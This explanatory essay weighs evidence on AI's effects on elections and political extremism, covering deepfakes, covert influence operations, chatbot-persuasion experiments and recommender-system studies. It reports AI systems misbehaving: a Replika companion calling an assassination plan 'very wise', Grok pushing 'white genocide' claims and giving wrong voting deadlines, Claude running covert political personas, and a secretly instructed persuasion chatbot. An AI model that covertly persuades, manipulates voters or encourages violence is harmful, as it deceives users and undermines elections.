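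Under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not those practices are called manipulation. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

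A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the FTC has found a violation. The reported requests also concern safety and privacy more than flattery or tactics for keeping users. An earlier FTC inquiry is more relevant to manipulation. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children.

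## Has AI interfered with elections?

Someone who says that AI has interfered with an election may mean that a campaign used it, that AI-generated material reached voters and changed their minds, or that it changed the result. There is plenty of evidence that campaigns use AI, but that evidence is little help in judging the other two claims, because even a widely watched fake video may not change anyone's vote.

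### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case predates ChatGPT and involves Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The company had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a personality quiz app that also collected information about the friends of people who took the quiz. It said it could predict voters' personalities and tailor advertisements to them, which would make its product a scoring system.

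Britain's data protection regulator seized Cambridge Analytica's files and reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used standard methods and widely available software. Some of its own staff had worried that its marketing exaggerated what it could do. The regulator also found that the company had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum, whose result people had also attributed to it. Personal data was misused, and Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for privacy failures in 2019, but nobody has shown that the advertisements changed many votes. Personalising arguments also made little difference in the British experiments on AI persuasion.

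### The Slovak recording and the Biden robocall

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. Slovak law restricts campaigning and coverage just before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer, and some news reports called it the first election swung by a deepfake.

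Smer won by about 148,000 votes, or 5 percentage points. For the recording to have changed the winner, roughly 74,000 people would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer because of it. There is no good evidence that so many did. In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), de Nadal and Jančárik argue that the technology gets too much of the blame, because Slovak politicians were already spreading disinformation and many voters were receptive to it.

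The New Hampshire case is better documented. In January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of people received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him received a $6 million fine from the federal communications regulator and faced 13 felony charges. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. Biden won the primary easily, although his supporters had to write in his name.

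### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been low in the polls, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days before the scheduled run-off. Its ruling mentioned the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", and people have cited the case as an example of AI interference ever since.

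The intelligence documents that Romania published before the ruling mostly concern TikTok promotion rather than AI. They describe a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and a businessman who paid $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that a rival party, the National Liberals, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping him.

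AI was certainly involved if the term includes TikTok's recommender system, which delivered the videos. But the main allegations were about hidden money and coordinated accounts, and the same money could have promoted videos made without AI. The court annulled the election because it considered the process unfair, so it didn't have to estimate how many votes the promotion had won or find that someone else would have come first without it.

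### How many votes could a fake move?

Suppose that 5 million people vote in a contest between two candidates. If 2% of them see a fake and 3% of those switch sides, the number who switch is:

5,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 3,000

Each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 3,000 switches move the margin by 6,000 votes, or 0.12 percentage points. If those voters stayed home instead, the margin would move by only 3,000 votes.

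Six thousand votes are enough to decide a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. In the first round of Romania's election, fewer than 3,000 votes separated third place from second, which led to the run-off. In most elections, however, 6,000 votes would make no difference. In Slovakia, about 83% of voters would have had to hear a fake with the same 3% success rate for it to account for Smer's entire lead.

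The 3% may also be too high. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Many people who see a fake about a politician already dislike that politician, so they wouldn't have voted for them anyway.

A shift of 0.12 points is also far too small for an opinion poll to detect, since a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. So when researchers report no evidence that AI changed a result, they can rule out large effects in lopsided elections much more confidently than small effects in close ones.

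### Counting AI in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and several groups counted the uses of AI in them. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found examples of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. Some of those elections had not yet taken place, so the final share may have been higher. The Institute also confirmed 16 viral fakes in the British general election (IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024)) and 27 in that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections combined (VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*).

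The Alan Turing Institute found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of AI content in the American presidential election, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. The Institute told the British Parliament that it thought AI had not meaningfully affected results that year, because misleading AI content was much rarer than false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already.

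In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

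For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, such as by hiring an actor or a video editor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, which found seven times as many "cheap fakes" (misleading edits made without AI) as AI fakes about the American election. One cheap fake slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris to make her seem drunk. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the difficult part of deceiving voters is distribution, which AI doesn't make easier.

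The argument about cost is persuasive for a single video that a party wants everyone to see, but weaker for a thousand fake accounts, each with its own opinions and writing style, because a few hundred dollars per account soon becomes expensive. The databases are also incomplete because they contain only fakes that somebody noticed, and so miss the most convincing ones and many that circulate in private messages. They also reflect the tools of 2024, which were much worse at video than today's.

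### Covert campaigns

Governments and their contractors also use AI to run fake accounts and news sites. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, a China-based operation spread fake videos about the outgoing president. *AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) reports that Microsoft called the operation the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election, but that others quickly exposed the deception.

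AI companies can see what covert influence campaigns ask their models to write. In May 2024, OpenAI described five such campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its products to write posts and comments. It rated none of them above 2 on an impact scale from 1 to 6, meaning that none had reached a large real audience. In October 2024, it reported that no operation it had caught trying to influence that year's elections had gone viral or built a lasting following. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024.

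In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote the personas' content and decided when each one should comment, like or share. None of the posts went viral, but the personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts.

These reports are the best evidence outsiders have about covert campaigns, but they cover only those the companies caught. An operation that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no record with any AI company. The companies also have an interest in showing that their products do little harm. Likes are a poor measure of an operation like the one that used Claude, because its personas seem to have been meant to build relationships over time.

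### The 2026 midterms

AI became a normal part of American campaigning in 2026. By one count, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements with AI-generated content by May, 164 by early September and 220 by 11 October. More than 70% of the 220 carried no notice that they contained AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). In the September count, advertisements without a notice accounted for 78% of the spending (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). By June,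 more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertisements, most commonly requiring a label on deepfakes (*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, 2026). No federal law requires this, and many uses of AI are not deepfakes, so a missing notice doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke the law.

The project looks for AI advertisements in news reports, searches for disclaimers and has its staff watch for AI imagery, so it misses uses that leave no visible trace. But the total spending overstates how much deception there was, because it includes the full cost of showing any advertisement that contains AI material, even if that is only a background shot of two people shaking hands.

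Some of the advertisements were plainly deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, one by the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue he never gave. PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI advertisements mocking Talarico within several days.

These figures don't show whether the advertisements won votes. That would require comparing them with the conventional attack advertisements the same campaign would have bought with the same money. AI may have made the advertisements cheaper without making them more effective. Barari, Lucas and Munger made a similar comparison in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. In their experiment with 5,750 Americans, a deepfake of a politician was no better than text or audio versions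 of the same made-up scandal at convincing people it had happened. Their deepfake was several years older than the ones in the Texas race, and so less realistic.

### Chatbots that campaign

Chatbots seem to be more persuasive than advertisements, at least when people agree to talk to them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran the experiment before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

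Two months before the American vote, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump (Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The larger shift was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", but he described the Canadian and Polish results as shockingly large.

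The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate when the chatbot argued for that candidate than when it argued for the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
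| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure overstates the effect of a single chatbot because it compares two that argued for opposing sides. Compared with people's answers before the conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her share by 2.1 points and the pro-Carney chatbot raised his by 5.0. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a lot about both candidates. When the researchers tested a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the effects again reached double digits, according to Vargiu and Nai.

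Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later. They estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained, or a quarter if everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original opinion. They based these estimates on how much each person's preference had changed at the two times. They also ran a stricter test, comparing the randomised groups directly, and found that about a quarter of the original effect remained, which they could not distinguish from zero. The share who said they would vote for Harris was still 3 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, but there was no lasting effect on the share for Trump.

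The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. An AI model checked the claims, and Lin and colleagues validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Their published examples suggest that the scores measure more than factual errors. For instance, a passage praising Harris's transparency scored 0 out of 100 because the model rated it as subjective and biased. The gap between left and right could therefore partly reflect what the model classifies as bias, although politically balanced groups of ordinary people found the same gap.

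Participants had agreed to talk to an AI they knew would try to persuade them, which many voters might not do. A campaign also may not need a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which conversations with Claude about immigration were no more persuasive than a video of a human advocate.

### Could a company do it secretly?

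The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience it could try to influence. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That was easy to notice, but a company that did this more subtly might steer its users for months without their knowing.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some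 of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their views.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the effect of the hidden persuasion corresponds to about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the effect of the open conversation to about 21 points.

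The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. But a lack of opportunity doesn't explain the whole result, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject. Participants were also more likely than the comparison group to rate the chatbot as biased, and less willing to go on using it.

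Elections may give chatbots even fewer chances to influence people. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterms. About 0.51% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked for advice on how to vote.

This is reassuring about secret persuasion through a chatbot's instructions, but less so if the chatbot is very popular. Suppose 40% of the 5 million voters in the earlier example use the same chatbot, and it gets 0.5% of those users to switch sides. The margin would move by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 points. That is more than three times the effect of the fake, because the chatbot reaches 20 times as many people. The experiment can't rule out an effect that small. It tested only a restrained instruction, and a company could also train its model to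 be more persuasive. On the other hand, people have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about basic income, and auditors could catch the company by asking its chatbot the same questions every week.

### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can also keep someone from voting by giving them the wrong deadline or polling place. In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, an American research group, had election officials and other experts put voters' questions to five leading language models. The experts rated about half of the answers inaccurate. The testers used the models through software for developers, so the public chatbots may have behaved differently. All five models are now obsolete.

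After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in nine states. Officials from five states complained, and X, the platform that offers Grok, began directing users with questions about voting to an official website. It is unclear whether anyone failed to vote because of an error like this, but false information about voting procedures can keep people from voting even if it doesn't change their opinions.

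### Distrust and real footage

Many researchers worry more that people will stop believing anything than that they will believe fakes. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 British people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain had less trust in news on social media. The study measured trust immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether years of exposure to deepfakes would make people more cynical or just more careful.

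Warning labels can also increase distrust. In an experiment by the AAPC Foundation, part of an American association of political consultants, AI disclaimers made people significantly more distrustful of the labeled videos, some of which were real (FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* warns that alarm about AI and elections could also reduce people's trust in democracy.

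Politicians can exploit this uncertainty by dismissing real evidence as fake, a tactic that researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno) tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans. Among people who read about a scandal, politicians who falsely called it misinformation kept more support than those who didn't respond. The excuse mostly failed among people who saw the scandal on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before realistic AI video was common, so the excuse may work better now.

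### Coordinated personas

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026) warns about large groups of AI personas that remember past conversations, join online communities and adjust their messages based on what works. Such a group wouldn't need a viral post to influence voters. If forty accounts on a local forum all seem to oppose a candidate, other members may conclude that most of their neighbours do too.

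This is a warning about what could happen, not an estimate of how often it does. The capabilities it describes already exist separately. The Alan Turing Institute found AI accounts that imitated American voters in 2024 (Intersec (2025)), the operation that Anthropic caught coordinated its personas automatically, and the Zurich experiment suggested that AI accounts can change minds on Reddit without being recognised as AI. A convincing swarm would be very hard to count from outside the platform, because each account would look like an ordinary person. Platforms could find one more easily because they can see whether accounts share devices, payment details or internet addresses.

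## Do AI systems make people more extreme?

Studies of AI and extremism measure three things. Some measure exposure, or how much extreme material a system shows people. Others measure polarisation, usually as dislike of people who support the other party and sometimes as a shift in opinions towards one end of a scale. A few concern violent extremism. Someone can watch white nationalist videos without believing them, and millions of Americans dislike the other party without attacking anyone, yet people often cite evidence of exposure as if it were evidence of violence. Violence is so rare that none of the experiments on recommender systems could have detected a change in it.

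### Facebook's 64%

The best-known number in this debate comes from a 2016 internal Facebook presentation. The Center for Humane Technology's Ledger of Harms quotes its claim that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", but does not mention that the presentation was about Germany.

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), published in the *Wall Street Journal*, revealed an internal Facebook presentation. A Facebook researcher had found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups, most of them private or secret. Most joins came from two features that suggested groups to users, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Other employees told the newspaper that the problem was not unique to Germany. Facebook did not explain how it had dealt with the findings, but a spokeswoman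 said the company had learned a lot since 2016. According to Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook*, Facebook later announced that the two features would no longer recommend political groups.

The figure shows that Facebook was actively promoting extremist groups and that its own staff knew. It measures how people joined, with no comparison to people who weren't shown the suggestions, so it doesn't show that 64% of the members would otherwise have stayed out. Someone who already wanted to join an anti-immigrant group might have clicked on the suggestion simply because it was easier than searching.

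A study of Amazon gives some idea of how large the gap can be. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, looked at products that suddenly became popular while demand for the items recommended beside them stayed flat. Any extra visits to those items must have come from the recommendations. They estimated that at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway, since a person buying winter gloves may well go on to look for a hat. If the same were true of the German groups, the recommendations would have caused at most:

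64% × 0.25 = 16% of joins

The true share could be much higher. Shoppers usually already know about hats, whereas a Facebook user may never have heard of a private group until Facebook suggested it. The published figure also lacks a comparison with ordinary groups. If recommendations also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, the tools were promoting groups in general rather than extremism in particular. Joining a group is only exposure, so the figure doesn't measure whether anyone's views changed.

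### The YouTube rabbit hole

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She argued that its recommender system kept offering people more extreme versions of whatever they were watching, an idea that became known as the rabbit hole. The filter bubble is a milder idea, in which the system offers more of the same view without making it more extreme.

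Early audits of YouTube reached different conclusions about whether its recommendations lead people to extreme content. Ribeiro and colleagues studied more than 330,000 videos and found that people who commented on moderately right-wing channels often went on to comment on white nationalist ones. YouTube recommended some white nationalist channels alongside the moderately right-wing ones, but the researchers found no direct recommendations to them from mainstream media. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded in 2019 that the algorithm favoured mainstream channels. Neither study used recommendations personalised to a viewing history, and *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that audits with simulated users had probably underestimated the problem. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 sockpuppet accounts with viewing histories. They found that YouTube directed right-wing accounts to ideologically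 extreme content, although the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations.

None of these designs separates the algorithm's effect from the user's own choices. An account that always clicks on the next suggestion shows what YouTube offers, but not what a person with the same history would have watched without those suggestions. Records of real viewing show what people watched, but not why.

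Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They took the viewing histories of 125 real Americans, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels, and had four automated accounts copy each one for 60 videos. By then YouTube had the same information about all four. One account went on copying the real person for another 60 videos. The others followed fixed rules, such as always playing the first recommendation in the sidebar. The researchers then subtracted how partisan the rule-followers' videos were from how partisan the real person's were:

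user's preference = real viewing − viewing that follows the recommendations

The result was positive under all three rules, meaning that people chose more partisan videos than the recommender system would have given them. The gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. If YouTube were pulling people towards extremes, the result would have been negative. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after 30 to 40 of these, but the homepage still showed a few after 90.

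These results are good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not making committed viewers more extreme in early 2023, but they can't show where the commitment came from. The real viewers had already been using YouTube, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that this method attributes to the viewers themselves. The histories also came from desktop computers, so they leave out what people watched on their phones.

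For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record what 1,181 American adults watched on YouTube, and what YouTube recommended to them, in the second half of 2020. About 6% watched at least one video from an extremist channel, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and 15% watched at least one from an "alternative" channel, a category that ranges from Joe Rogan to the far-right activist Laura Loomer. 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

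Most of this audience had apparently sought out the videos. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of such channels, and about half of all views followed a visit to another website. Hostility towards women, measured in most participants by a survey two years earlier, predicted time spent on both kinds of channel.

Chen and colleagues also counted rabbit holes, which they defined strictly as cases where a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without subscribing to any channel of that kind. This happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of video visits. For 1% of participants, the recommendation led to an extremist channel. That is around a dozen people, so the estimate is rough, but 1% of YouTube's 250 million American users would be 2.5 million people. Most of them presumably watched briefly and moved on. The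 researchers call their count a lower bound and note that the people most open to such material may have found it, and subscribed, before the study began.

YouTube changed its recommender system in 2019 and said that viewing of "borderline" content from recommendations then fell by at least 50%. Tufekci was writing about the older system. Nobody can now rebuild it, so we can't tell from the later studies whether she was right at the time.

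### Do slanted recommendations change minds?

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how recommendations affect opinions, using an imitation of YouTube that the researchers built. In four experiments, 8,883 Americans watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants chose each new video from four recommendations. For a random half of them, three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched, while the rest saw two that agreed and two that disagreed. Because the split was random, any difference between the groups came from the algorithm.

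The share of conservative videos that conservatives chose was 12 percentage points higher with the slanted version, and the share of liberal videos that liberals chose was 6 points higher. The slanted version had little effect on their policy opinions. In one of the three experiments, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05. No other effects on policy opinions were detected. A fourth experiment imitated a rabbit hole by playing fixed sequences of videos, and increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect than steady ones.

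The experiments could detect small changes in opinion. Moderates' opinions shifted according to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, at least when the recommendations that followed were slanted. But people watched for 23 minutes on average, and Tufekci was worried about the effect of years of watching. The researchers also avoided white nationalism and vaccine conspiracies for ethical reasons. Most Americans already have opinions about guns and the minimum wage, and they might be easier to lead on a subject they have never thought about.

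### What ranking does to hostility

Social media feeds could polarise people without leading anyone to an extremist channel, by favouring hostile posts. Horwitz and Seetharaman describe one way this could happen. Under Facebook's system, someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had more influence on what others saw than someone who reacted to 15, and the most active users were far more partisan than average. Staff proposed reducing these users' influence, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed but weakened the measure by 80%.

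*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each tweet in random order. Political tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.75 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other side (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17). Users also said they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

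Ranking tweets by what users say they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets this way, hostility fell, but almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side. They saw about as many attacks on the other side as before.

These answers record a reaction to a single tweet, which may be brief. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting effects in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, a study conducted with Meta. For three months around the 2020 American election, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users. The experiment involved about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook it also contained fewer uncivil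 posts. It had no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party or how far apart their opinions were.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the experiment did not test Facebook's normal algorithm. Around the election, Meta had introduced dozens of emergency "break glass" measures to calm its feeds, and the share of untrustworthy news that users saw fell while they were in force. The experiment may therefore have compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Meta replied that it had announced the measures publicly at the time, which answers a charge of secrecy but leaves open what the experiment would have found in an ordinary month.

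### Two experiments on X

Two later teams ran experiments without the platform's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that re-sorted people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and the extension treated posts with at least four of them as hostile. The experiment involved 1,256 Americans over ten days in the summer of 2024. After a three-day baseline, the extension spent seven days pushing hostile posts far down some people's feeds and adding extra ones to others'.

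On a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Judging by past trends, Americans' feelings towards the other party take roughly three years to change by that much. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero, however (the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06). The researchers took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so the effect might have vanished a week later. They also recruited during an election campaign, and only people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds.

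Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm as X ran it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

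Switching it on moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and current affairs. For example, people became 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching it off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party.

The likely reason for the asymmetry is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those accounts. Those users still see the accounts after switching to a chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't undo its effects. Another possible explanation is that users who had actively chosen the chronological feed differed from those who kept the default in ways the researchers hadn't measured and so couldn't adjust for.

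People can move to the right without becoming extreme. A moderate who starts to worry more about crime and immigration has changed their mind about politics, as people also do after reading a newspaper. The finding is better evidence of the platform owner's power than of radicalisation.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from differences in what they changed. The Meta and X experiments both tested switching an algorithm off, and both found that this had no effect on political attitudes. Neither found an effect on dislike of the other party. Meta's users had spent years with a ranked feed before the experiment began. If the algorithm had already shaped whom they followed and what they believed, removing it for three months may have been too late to reverse those effects.

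The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues did change how much participants disliked the other party, probably because it altered only the hostile posts. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it showed users less uncivil content but more political content. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert similarly argued that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

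The platforms and the questions also differed. X is much more political than Instagram, and its owner's preferences may affect what it promotes. The X experiment asked about current news, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, while the Meta experiment took place during a presidential election, when most people had already picked a side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

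Like other field experiments, these don't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write them, and then even a chronological feed would contain more angry posts. The comparison groups would see those posts too, so the experiments wouldn't detect the effect. The finding that leaving Facebook for four weeks in 2018 reduced polarisation fits this idea, but people who leave also lose everything else on the platform.

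I think ranking for engagement probably makes political hostility somewhat worse on X. The evidence for this effect on Facebook and Instagram is weak.

### From posts to violence

The best evidence that social media contributes to violence concerns whole platforms, not their algorithms. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) examined attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts increased on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. This link largely disappeared during local internet outages and national Facebook outages. Local prejudice alone can't easily explain the pattern, because it would persist during an outage. But an outage cuts off private messages and group chats as well as ranked posts, so the study doesn't show how much the recommender system contributed.

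### Attackers who used chatbots

Police now routinely find chatbot conversations on the devices of people who commit serious violence, and a few of these cases are well known. The significance of each case depends on whether the chatbot gave the attacker a motive, the means, or neither.

The clearest example of encouragement is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion called Sarai. When he told it that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise". However, he wanted revenge for a 1919 British massacre in India, and before he created Sarai he had already applied for military and police jobs to get close to the royal family. He was also psychotic by the time of the break-in. The chatbot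 may have strengthened his resolve, as chatbots seem to have strengthened some people's delusions, but it did not give him the idea.

In two American cases in 2025, chatbots may have helped provide the means for an attack. Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day, had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information, along with warnings. In May, a bomber died attacking a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. His motive was a belief that it is wrong to bring people into existence, and no public evidence suggests that he got this belief from a chatbot. Whether the chatbots made either attack possible depends on how much of the same information the men could have found with a search engine, and they could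 probably have found most of it.

In a fourth case, the conversations were a missed warning. OpenAI banned a user's account for violent content months before that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company did not tell the police at the time because it saw no sign of an imminent threat. The ban doesn't show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely.

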